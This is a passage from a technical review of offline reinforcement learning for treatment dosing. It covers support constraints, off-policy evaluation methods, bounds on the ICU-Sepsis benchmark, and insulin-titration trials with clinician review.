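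The experiments used the characteristics of 5,476 ventilated patients from MIMIC-IV and gene measurements from 9,659 people with cancer. The doses and outcomes were simulated, which let Schweisthal and colleagues calculate each policy's regret, the gap between its average outcome and the best possible one. They trained each policy five times and kept the version with the best score on validation data:

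| Dose-response network | Ventilation: regret without limit / with limit | Chemotherapy: regret without limit / with limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.02 / 0.03 | 1.94 / 1.78 |
| Separate effect for each dose | 2.13 / 0.07 | 3.64 / 0.06 |
| Joint effect of all doses | 2.81 / 0.04 | 2.52 / 0.03 |
| Simulated clinicians | 1.21 | 1.06 |

Without the limit, most of the policies did worse than the simulated clinicians, partly because the researchers had to choose among the five versions of each policy by predicted outcome. For chemotherapy, this favoured the most overestimated version of the joint-effect policy, which had a regret of 2.52, while the five versions averaged 0.94. The ordinary network's regret of 0.02 for ventilation was mostly luck, since its five versions averaged 1.44.

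The limit can't correct a network's errors on common combinations. For chemotherapy, the ordinary network had a regret of 1.78 even with the limit, which was worse than the simulated clinicians' regret.

### Where the simulation was too easy

In the main simulation, the best combination for each patient was also the one that clinicians were most likely to give, so a limit that favours common combinations could never exclude it. A rule that gave each patient the combination clinicians were most likely to choose for them would have had zero regret without predicting any outcomes.

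The best doses also hardly differed between patients. By the paper's formula, the best dose of each drug is always between 20% and 25% of its full range, so giving everyone 22.5% of the range for both drugs would have a regret of at most about 0.08. Schweisthal and colleagues also tested dose bins, assuming perfect knowledge of the outcomes but allowing only evenly spaced doses. Regret fell from about 0.95 with four levels per drug to about 0.05 with five, because one of the five levels is exactly 25% of the range.

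The simulation also draws each dose independently given the patient's characteristics. If two doses are each common for a patient, their combination is common too, so the gap in the ventilator example cannot arise. A harder version gives each drug two common doses, which makes the most common combination a less reliable guide. The joint-effect policies with the limit still did well there, with average regrets of 0.07 and 0.03, but this version also drew the two doses independently.

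The experiments are therefore good evidence that an unrestricted policy exploits errors in regions the data cover poorly, and that the limit prevents this. They don't show that the method finds better treatment than a sensible fixed dose.

### From one decision to a sequence

The method handles a single decision. In the ventilation example, it takes the last measurements before ventilation begins and recommends one pair of settings. This avoids bootstrapping, but the policy can't account for how those settings affect later choices. Schweisthal and colleagues leave sequences of doses to future work.

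For sequential decisions, *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced SPOT, which adds a similar density term to the actor's objective. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) + α ln β(π(s) | s), so halving the density of a dose lowers the objective by 0.69α. This term penalises rare doses without strictly excluding them, and it favours the most common doses even among well-supported ones. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to remove that preference, so that the policy can choose freely among doses whose density is above a threshold.

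With more drugs, each combination of doses appears in fewer patient records, whatever the constraint. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, take almost the opposite approach and estimate the value of rare combinations by adding up the drugs' separate effects. Yousuf and colleagues later did the same for ventilator settings. For two drugs with five dose levels each, this reduces the number of values to estimate in each state from 25 to 9. Tang and colleagues show that the sum can still identify the best combination when the drugs reinforce each other.

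As with ventilator settings, adding up the drugs' separate effects misses harmful interactions, such as when two sedatives each help alone but together stop the patient's breathing. Tang and colleagues recommend using medical knowledge to check whether adding effects is reasonable.

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits of this kind cannot close the gap in coverage when actions are very complex. Its method sorts actions into a few broad strategies, learns which strategy suits each case, and then draws actions from the original decision-maker until one fits the chosen strategy. A strategy's estimated value therefore still applies, whereas a dose bin's does not if staff start choosing different doses within it. The paper tests the method on generated text, not on drugs.

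### Hard caps set by clinicians

A hospital can also simply forbid doses above a fixed maximum. Take the critic that wrongly places the peak at 18.5 units, and suppose the cap is 20 units and the records support doses from 8 to 14:

| Rule | Doses allowed | Dose chosen | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cap | 0 to 20 | 18.5 | 0.44 |
| Quasi-optimal range, μ = 0.05 | 16.6 to 20.4 | Any in the range | −0.13 to 0.81 |
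| Limit to well-covered doses | 8 to 14 | 14 | 1.00 |

The cap prevents only the most extreme doses, so the policy can still choose a bad dose below it. The limit to well-covered doses does best here, but only because clinicians had already tried the best dose, 14 units. If they had never given more than 11 units, that limit would have restricted the policy to 11 at most, with a value of 0.75, while a cap of 20 would still have allowed 14.

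Caps on individual settings also allow dangerous combinations. Yousuf and colleagues let their continuous ventilator policies choose 3 to 12 ml/kg per breath and 5 to 60 breaths a minute. At both maximums, the ventilator would deliver 720 ml/kg a minute, or about 50 litres for a 70 kg patient, five times the amount in the earlier example. Clinicians could cap the product as well, but they would have to anticipate each such interaction.

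A cap has the advantage of relying on neither the critic nor the records. If charting errors made a tenfold overdose look common, a limit based on the propensity score could allow that dose, but a cap would still block it. It therefore makes sense to combine a cap with a limit on coverage. A quasi-optimal range could then show clinicians which of the remaining doses the critic rates about equally.

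## The ICU-Sepsis benchmark: what records can say about treatments rarely given

A policy that stays within the range of doses clinicians often gave is also easier to evaluate from old records. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) still produce an estimate when a policy recommends doses outside that range, but the estimate is then not based on how patients fared on those doses.

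### Importance weights

WIS gives each past patient a weight, which is a product over all of that patient's decisions:

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/β(a₂ | s₂) × …

The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, ΣwG / Σw. Patients count for most if they received doses that the new policy favours and clinicians rarely gave. Take three invented patients with two decisions each, and let the return be 1 for survival and 0 for death:

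| Patient | π at each decision | β at each decision | Weight | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 1 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 0 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 1 |

The estimated survival is 66.56/67.2, or 99%. If patient C had died, the estimate would be 4%. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much the estimate depends on a few patients, and here it is 1.1 out of 3.

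Real studies have the same problem. For the stroke policies in Rhee's study, the effective sample size was about 94 of 44,894 patients (0.21%), even though each patient had only two decisions. Rhee therefore ruled out importance sampling.

Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight under a learned sepsis policy. These patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which the clinician and the policy can differ. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

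These counts are so low partly because a policy that picks one action per state gives zero weight to any patient whose treatment differed even once. Researchers often soften such a policy before evaluating it. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes the usual method, which gives the preferred action a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the others.

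Softening can hide a complete lack of support. Suppose half of the clinicians gave a low dose and half a middle dose, and the policy recommends a high dose that nobody gave. After softening, the policy gives the low and middle doses a probability of 0.005 each, so every patient has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. WIS divides by the total weight, which cancels the 0.01, and returns the clinicians' average outcome as the value of the high dose. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full number of patients and doesn't reveal the problem.

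In their defence of the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, regardless of which was right.

### Counting patients on nearby doses

When a policy outputs one exact dose on a continuous scale, as DDPG does, almost no past patient received precisely that dose. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, solve this for single decisions by also counting patients whose doses were close:

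V = 1/(nh) × Σ K((π(s) − a)/h) × y / f(a | s)

Here n is the number of patients, y is a patient's outcome, and f is the generalised propensity score. The kernel K is largest when the given and recommended doses agree, and the bandwidth h sets how far apart they can be. One common kernel is ¾(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere, where u is the difference between the two doses divided by h. If the recommended dose is 14 units and the bandwidth is 2, the kernel value is 0.75 for a patient who got 14 units, 0.56 for one who got 13, and zero for one who got 11.

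A wide bandwidth includes more patients but mixes in outcomes from other doses. In the earlier three-dose example, the true value was highest at 14 units and fell on both sides. If clinicians had given doses throughout the range, the estimate at 14 units would be too low by 0.02 on average with a bandwidth of 2, and by 0.20 with a bandwidth of 6. The bias grows with h², while the variance is proportional to 1/(nh), so the estimate with the wider bandwidth has about a third of the variance.

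Kallus and Zhou show that the best bandwidth is proportional to n^(−1/5), so a hospital would need 32 times as many patients to halve the bandwidth. The variance doubles if the recommended dose is half as common.

Their proofs require that clinicians sometimes gave the recommended dose. Suppose patients got only 8, 11 or 14 units and the policy recommends 20, where the true value is 0. With a bandwidth of 5, no patient's dose is close enough to 20 to count. With a bandwidth of 7, the patients on 14 units count, so the kernel in effect replaces the policy's dose with the nearest recorded one. The version of the formula that divides by the total weight then returns those patients' average outcome, which is 1.

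When a policy recommends the maximum permitted dose, half of the kernel lies above the limit, where there can't be any patients, so the basic formula gives about half the true value. Kallus and Zhou correct this by dividing by the share of the kernel that lies within the permitted range.

Treatment courses with many decisions are harder still, because overlap shrinks with each decision. In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) instead use a kernel while training an evaluation critic, and learn which differences between actions matter most. Their method was considerably more accurate than the others they tested.

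However, kernel methods do not always perform well. The method in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), which also covers single decisions, did much worse when rewards were continuous.

### A second critic with the same gaps

FQE does not need matching patients. It trains a critic on the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π is the finished policy, and estimates the policy's value by averaging the critic's values over patients' starting states. But this critic also extrapolates, and a straight line fitted to patients on 8, 11 and 14 units again gives 20 units a value of 2.08. Testing on a separate group of patients doesn't help if they also received only those three doses.

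*RoboFQE* (2026) tested FQE on robots. The estimates were accurate for trained policies whose actions the data covered, but FQE overestimated a policy that acted at random. That policy failed every task, so its true value was zero. FQE gave it values of about 0.18 to 0.25 on one group of tasks and 0.36 to 0.55 on two others, as high as the values for trained policies or higher.

Tang and Wiens obtained much better results in a sepsis simulator, where they ranked 96 policies by estimated value and compared the rankings with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.89 for FQE, 0.74 for WIS and below 0.3 for the original critics' estimates. However, the training data came from 10,000 simulated patients whose treatment was chosen at random from eight options, so every option was well covered. In hospital data, clinicians don't choose treatments at random and some treatments are rarely given,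 and FQE had already overestimated the value of policies trained on binned insulin data.

Some studies, such as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), report both an FQE estimate and a doubly robust estimate. The doubly robust estimator starts from a critic's estimate and corrects it with the importance-weighted errors in patients who received the policy's treatment. This study trains three FQE networks for each policy and averages them. It also limits extreme importance ratios and repeats the analysis without that limit.

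Agreement between the two estimates is useful evidence where the records cover the policy's doses. Outside that range, the doubly robust method has no patient data for correcting the critic, so the two estimates can agree because both contain the same error. Averaging three networks trained on the same records may not remove that error. Combining methods can also make the ranking of policies worse. In Tang and Wiens's simulator, a doubly robust combination of WIS and FQE had a rank correlation of 0.64, lower than either method alone.

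### A benchmark with mostly invented outcomes

Researchers can avoid these estimators by turning the records into a simulator and running each policy in it. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) did this with the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They followed the AI Clinician's method, with similar patient clusters and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A policy earns 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, without discounting, so its value is the survival rate in the simulator.

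The records still have to supply the outcome of every action. ICU-Sepsis estimates an action's outcomes from the data only if clinicians took it more than 20 times in that state. The current version has 713 states and 17,825 combinations of state and action, of which 2,238 meet this threshold. A rule sets the outcomes for the other 15,587, or 87%.

With the AI Clinician's threshold of 5, Choudhary and colleagues found that the best policy had a survival rate of 96%, compared with 77% in the records. They suspect that it relied on a few rare actions that happened to turn out well. A treatment that works in 78% of patients has a 23% chance of working in all of six patients, but only a 0.5% chance of working in all of 21. Raising the threshold to 20 lowered the best survival rate to 88%.

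By default, the benchmark gives a rare action the average effect of the supported actions in the same state. In the simulation, a very high vasopressor dose that no clinician gave to such patients therefore works as well as an average choice among the usual treatments. The software also has an option that makes every rare action fatal.

Choudhary and colleagues reject the second rule as artificial. Under it, much of an algorithm's apparent progress would come from learning to avoid the fatal actions, which isn't the problem they want to study. They consider rare actions unavailable, and include the averaging rule for software that requires every action to be available in every state. They also warn against using the benchmark to guide treatment.

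The choice of rule greatly changes the results. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) calculates that under the default averaging rule, a policy that chooses at random has a survival rate of 0.780, almost the same as the 0.782 for the clinicians' own policy. If rare actions are treated as fatal, the random policy's rate falls to 0.008 and the clinicians' to 0.416.

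### Upper and lower bounds

Alif and colleagues ask what range of values is possible given only the supported actions, rather than choosing one rule. Death is the worst outcome in the benchmark, so assuming that rare actions kill the patient gives a lower bound, whatever those actions really do. If rare actions always saved the patient, the value would exceed the lower bound by p, the probability that the policy takes at least one rare action during a stay. Without further assumptions, this is the upper bound.

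Alif and colleagues lower the upper bound by assuming "no hidden benefit", meaning that taking a rare action once, and then following the policy, is no better than taking an average supported action in the same state. Under this assumption, the averaging rule gives the upper bound.

| Policy | Chance of a rare action during a stay | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
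| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best policy using supported actions only | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, supported actions only | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, all actions | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| CQL, all actions | 4% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The clinicians' lower bound is a worst case rather than a forecast. Only 12% of their decisions are rare treatments, but nearly half of simulated stays include at least one. Real patients received those treatments too, and 77% of all patients in the records survived, so rare treatments were not always fatal. The benchmark discards this information because there are too few cases to estimate each treatment's effect separately.

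The assumption that rarely given treatments have no hidden benefit is also hardest to defend when applied to clinicians' decisions, because their unrecorded reasons for choosing an unusual treatment may make it the better choice for that patient. Data on the treatments given more often cannot show whether this is true.

### Which comparisons are certain

Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified when one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Suppose that a state has two supported doses, with survival rates of 80% and 70%. Policy A always gives the better dose, so its survival rate is 80%. Policy B gives that dose 90% of the time and a rare dose 10% of the time:

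| Assumed survival on the rare dose | Policy B's survival |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 72% |
| 75% (average of the supported doses) | 79.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 82% |

Policy A is better if there is no hidden benefit, but the comparison is not certified without that assumption. The ranking changes once the rare dose's survival rate passes 80%, a fifth of the way from 75% to 100%. Alif and colleagues call this fraction, here 0.2, the breakdown value. When a claim has a low breakdown value, even a small hidden benefit can make it wrong.

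They applied the method to policies from 20 algorithms, trained on 50 datasets simulated from the benchmark. They certified 53.5% of all comparisons without the assumption, but almost all of these were between policies that never take rare actions. When at least one policy might take a rare action, they certified only 6.6% of comparisons without the assumption and 46.3% with it.

Many of the additional claims are fragile. If rare actions had a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, the share would drop from 46.3% to 24.9%. For BCQ with all actions allowed, that tenth would raise survival by only 0.4 percentage points.

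In a separate set of 19 policies, including those in the table of bounds, none was certain to beat the clinicians without the assumption. Even the best policy using supported actions has a survival rate of 0.875, below the clinicians' upper bound of 0.892. With the assumption, 11 policies beat the clinicians. If a researcher reported only the default scores, readers could not tell that these 11 results depend on the assumption.

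The benchmark also cannot show whether restricting a policy to common treatments does any harm. Under either rule, a rare action is never better than the best supported action, so excluding rare actions cannot make the best policy worse. If a rare treatment were better than usual care for real patients, ICU-Sepsis could not reward a policy for using it.

### Checking the bounds in simulators

ICU-Sepsis has no true values to check these claims against, so Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator whose workings they knew exactly. The simulator has 606 patient states and eight treatment options. They simulated up to 10,000 hospital stays, marked the rare actions, and compared the certified rankings with the true ones.

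With the true effects of the supported actions, none of the 152,237 certified claims was wrong. For 110,330 of them, this follows from the mathematics. Only the other 41,907 could have been wrong, because they rely on the assumption of no hidden benefit. That assumption was likely to hold in this simulator, though, because its doctors mostly chose the best treatment and rare actions were mostly harmful.

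In artificial decision problems designed so that rare actions were beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that needed the assumption were wrong. The breakdown value identified most of the unreliable claims, and only 3% of claims with a value above 0.5 were wrong.

A real benchmark has to estimate the effects of supported actions too. When Alif and colleagues estimated these effects in the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of the certified claims were wrong. Most of the errors were in comparisons between policies that never took rare actions, so the bounds could not have caught them. In one setting, five such policies scored 0.444 to 0.453 on the benchmark, slightly above a version of IQL at 0.440, but their true values of 0.364 to 0.422 were below IQL's 0.431.

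The intervals can be widened to allow for sampling error. An approximate method that does this by resampling the hospital stays reduced errors from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven test settings, but the share of comparisons it could certify fell from 80.2% to 49.6%. Intervals with a mathematical guarantee were too wide to certify any comparisons.

Grouping different patients into one state can do more damage. When the benchmark recorded whether patients had diabetes, 7.5% of certified claims were wrong. When it omitted this information, which the simulated doctors could still see, 43.7% were wrong. Hiding glucose as well reduced the share to 9.8%, so the size of the error is hard to predict. ICU-Sepsis sorts thousands of patients into 713 states and could contain errors of this kind.

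### From dose bins to continuous doses

Alif and colleagues prove their results only for a finite set of states and actions, so any extension to continuous doses is an inference. The lower bound should carry over, because it only requires assuming the worst possible outcome whenever a dose lacks support. The bound is less useful the more often a policy recommends such doses. If a policy recommends an unsupported dose at 10% of decisions, independently each time, 57% of patients will get at least one within eight decisions. The best-case and worst-case survival estimates would then differ by 57 percentage points.

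Counting cases is harder with continuous doses, because researchers would have to decide which nearby doses count as the same. A narrow definition would leave almost every dose unsupported, while a broad one would hide differences between doses, as wide bins do. The averaging rule is even harder to justify, because the average outcome of patients on 8 and 14 units poorly predicts the outcome at 20, and the records do not establish that it is an upper bound.

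A limit on how quickly outcomes can change with the dose is probably a better starting point. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use limits of this kind to calculate upper and lower bounds on a policy's value where the records have no overlap. In the three-dose example, the steepest change between recorded doses is 0.25 per unit. If the value never changes faster than that, and the recorded values are exact, the possible range widens with distance from the highest recorded dose:

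| Dose (units) | Possible value | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | −0.50 to 2.50 | 0 |

Unlike a count of rare actions, these bounds distinguish a small step beyond usual practice from a large one. But they depend on the chosen limit. If clinicians had given only 11 and 14 units, a limit of 0.1 per unit would have fitted the records, and the range at 20 units would have been 0.4 to 1.6, which excludes the true value. Choosing a safe limit therefore requires pharmacological knowledge of how sharply patients' responses can change beyond the recorded doses.

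## Insulin in hospital patients: from records to a human trial

The most direct way to learn the effects of a policy's doses is to give them to patients, but researchers have rarely done this. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Three had a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied on old records alone.

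Of the three human trials, only *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested drug doses, adjusting insulin for hospital patients. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) personalised a rehabilitation programme for patients with incontinence after prostate surgery. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) set the strength of electrical pulses from a brain implant.

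Gao and colleagues used DDPG to choose the strength of the pulses, which works much like a continuous dose. Every two seconds, their policy set the strength anywhere from zero to the fixed level clinicians had chosen for the patient. In about 15 hours of testing on four patients, the policies used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation. Most comparisons of symptoms showed no significant difference, but so little testing could easily miss one.

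DDPG had advantages here that hospital records don't offer. The early training data came from strengths chosen at random within a tolerable range. After each monthly visit, Gao and colleagues added the new results to the data, so the critic could learn from the results of the policies' own choices. The clinicians' setting was also a hard cap.

### The insulin policy and its patient model

Wang and colleagues had only past records to train on, covering 119,941 days of treatment for 12,981 patients with type 2 diabetes at two Shanghai hospitals. The patients had insulin injected under the skin, and the researchers excluded anyone using an insulin pump or steroids. The patients had no acute illness or surgery, so they were much easier to treat than patients in intensive care.

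The system divides each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a patient responds to a dose, as Eghbali and colleagues did for their sedation policy. Its glucose predictions for test patients were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/l (38 mg/dl), about a third of the width of the target range. That figure comes from doses clinicians gave, so it doesn't show how accurate the network is for other doses.

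The policy can choose doses from 1 to 40. Three terms shape its training:

- For recorded doses, training raises or lowers the policy's probability of giving them according to the glucose results that followed.
- For doses the policy tries on the patient model, training does the same using predicted results.
- An imitation term penalises the difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's.

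Only the patient model can give the policy credit for a dose the clinician did not choose. The researchers weighted the imitation term and the term based on simulated results equally, but each term's influence also depends on its size.

Imitation matters even more because the reward penalizes dangerous and mildly abnormal results almost equally. The printed formula seems to have a misplaced bracket, but in its usual form the reward is 1 at about 112 mg/dl and −1 for every reading below 70 or above about 220. A glucose of 30 mg/dl, which can be fatal, therefore gets the same reward as a reading of 230. Any extra caution about severe lows has to come from the clinicians' doses.

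The system plans the next day's treatment by comparing sequences of seven doses that the policy proposes and picking the one with the highest predicted value. This search could select a sequence that scores well only because of errors in the patient model, but the policy's training makes it unlikely to propose doses far from usual practice. On test records, its doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units, and by 1.20 units on an external test set. The policy therefore stayed close to practice, but these figures don't measure how much of that came from the imitation term.

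### Tests before the trial

Wang and colleagues tested the system in stages before using it in the trial:

| Stage | Patients | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records from a hospital that supplied training data | 40 | Average difference from an expert panel's doses | System 1.18 units; junior doctors 1.46, intermediate 1.27, senior 0.95 |
| Records from another hospital | 45 | Panel's blinded choice between the system's plan and the doctor's | Panel preferred the system's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% on repeat |
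| Bedside review | 20 | Whether endocrinologists would use the plan | 77.5% adopted at the second review, more than at the first |

The blinded comparison is fairly strong evidence that the plans looked sensible, since the experts did not know which ones came from the system. But all three stages measure expert opinion, and experts could rate an unusual dose badly even if it was better for the patient, or rate a wrong dose well because it looked normal.

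Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in bedside adoption to growing trust. Their description suggests that the second review covered the same plans. If so, the doctors became more willing to accept doses that had not improved.

### Sixteen patients, with no control group

The trial took place at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai between June and October 2022, with 16 patients and no control group. Doctors chose each patient's initial insulin regimen, and the system then adjusted the doses for up to five days. Doctors reviewed its recommendations twice a day, could reject any of them, and accepted 90.2%.

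| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean glucose from finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/l (200 mg/dl) | 8.6 mmol/l (155 mg/dl) |
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dl) | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 250 mg/dl | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dl | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose control clearly improved, and time with low glucose hardly changed. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as glucose below 40 mg/dl or an episode that required another person's help. But the trial had only 16 patients, so this result is compatible with a true risk as high as 17% per patient.

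One would also expect this improvement without the system. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals. When planning the trial, Wang and colleagues estimated that doctors' own insulin adjustments would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/l from a starting level of 11, which is exactly how much it fell in the trial. The trial therefore shows that the system can work on a ward under supervision, which was the trial's stated purpose, but not that it doses better than doctors.

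### A randomised trial of a related system

A larger trial from the same hospital did have a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses set by either an AI system or senior endocrinologists. Treatment lasted five days, and doctors again reviewed the system's recommendations.

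Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance that anything up to 6 points worse, or about 86 minutes a day, would count as noninferior, so the system met their criterion. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dl was similar, at 3.3% and 3.1%, and neither group had a reading below 40.

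This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because both groups received hospital meals and close attention. A system that matches specialists with more than ten years' experience would also be useful on wards that have no such specialists.

However, this result may not be evidence about reinforcement learning, because Ying and colleagues describe their system only as machine learning. For its development, they cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rather than the paper by Wang and colleagues. Several researchers worked on both trials, so the systems may be related, but the result can't simply be credited to the policy that Wang and colleagues tested.

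*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, notes that the term "AI-assisted" covers many different computational approaches. Counting all these trials as tests of policies learned by reinforcement learning would therefore overstate the number of such tests.

### What a doctor's approval can and cannot catch

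Requiring a doctor's approval protects patients in a trial, but it limits what the trial can show about unusual doses. Suppose a system recommends 100 doses. Ninety are ordinary and lead to low glucose 1% of the time, while ten are unusual and lead to it 30% of the time. If doctors replace all ten with ordinary doses, low glucose follows 1% of the doses given, compared with 3.9% if patients had received every dose the system recommended.

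A trial with this kind of review measures how the system and the doctors perform together. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, doctors rejected about one in ten recommendations, which may well have included the most unusual doses. The main results give the overall rejection rate, but not the size of the rejected doses or what the doctors gave instead. The trial also could not show whether any of the rejected doses would have worked better or worse than usual care.

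In the randomised trial, doctors accepted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%), so their refusals can't have had much direct effect on the results. Such a high acceptance rate could mean that nearly every recommendation was good, or that the doctors had stopped checking carefully. Either way, the trial probably included few doses that would surprise a specialist. It also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom a usual dose is more likely to be wrong.

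Requiring a doctor's approval also works only if the doctor can recognise a bad dose. Wang and colleagues suggest that their system could especially help junior doctors and doctors outside endocrinology. But in their test, junior doctors' doses were further from the expert panel's than the system's were. A junior doctor who disagrees with the system may be right about that patient, but has less reason than an expert to be confident, so a junior doctor's approval is likely to be a weaker safeguard.

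Whether a clinician can approve each dose also depends on how often it changes. A doctor can review insulin injections once or twice a day, but nobody could approve a change in brain stimulation every two seconds, so Gao and colleagues relied on a cap instead. Insulin infusions in intensive care fall in between, because nurses may adjust them many times a day.

Learning about an unusual dose requires giving it to some patients. A trial could randomly assign patients to one of two doses that their doctor considers acceptable, much as Gao and colleagues varied stimulation within a tolerable range. This would add evidence about doses near the edge of usual practice without letting the policy choose whichever dose has the highest estimated value.

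### Insulin4RL and the changes it leaves out

Neither insulin trial took place in intensive care, the setting for which Frost and Harris built the Insulin4RL dataset. Even before any algorithm runs, the dataset limits what a policy can do.

Frost and Harris treated changes of more than 5.5 units an hour as outliers and removed them from the labelled decisions to keep models within a safer range. A policy can choose one of the 14 smaller changes, leave the rate alone, or stop the infusion, so it cannot recommend larger increases, such as 8 units an hour.

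This rule works like a hard cap and also removes charting errors, such as a rate of 50 entered in place of 5. But it makes the records look more uniform than the actual care was. Suppose that among 100 similar patients with very high glucose, nurses raised the rate by 3 units an hour for 70 and by 8 for the other 30. After filtering, only the 70 remain, and the increase of 8 seems to have no support. Neither training nor evaluation can then show which increase worked better.

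The filter may also remove examples of urgent care. If a nurse cuts the infusion from 12 to 4 units an hour after a low reading, the change is 8 units an hour, so the filter removes that decision. It is unclear whether the same rule applies when a nurse stops a fast infusion completely. If it does, a policy could still recommend stopping from 12 units an hour, but the training data would contain no examples of what happens next.

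Limiting each change does not limit the final rate. Three increases of 5 units an hour would take an infusion from 2 to 17 units an hour. The median episode in Insulin4RL has 17 decisions over 28 hours, roughly one every 100 minutes, so the three increases could take little more than three hours. A safe system would also need a limit on the total rate, preferably one that depends on the patient.

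Frost and Harris trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on these data. The cloned policy's dose changes differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.61 units an hour, about one step on the dose scale. In fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), all versions of IQL and CQL scored above both the recorded care and the cloned policy, and IQL that discounted rewards by elapsed time scored highest. The paper shows the scores only in a graph.

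FQE's estimate for the recorded care closely matched the actual returns. This is a useful check, but predicting the return of a policy that departs from that care is much harder. Frost and Harris warn that FQE is prone to extrapolation error. They also warn that nurses may have acted on bedside signs missing from the records, a problem their simulated trial did not have.

Removing large changes means FQE never has to estimate the value of an increase of 8 units an hour. It may still have to estimate the value of an increase of 5 for a patient whose glucose is already falling, because that change is allowed even if nurses almost never made it for such a patient.
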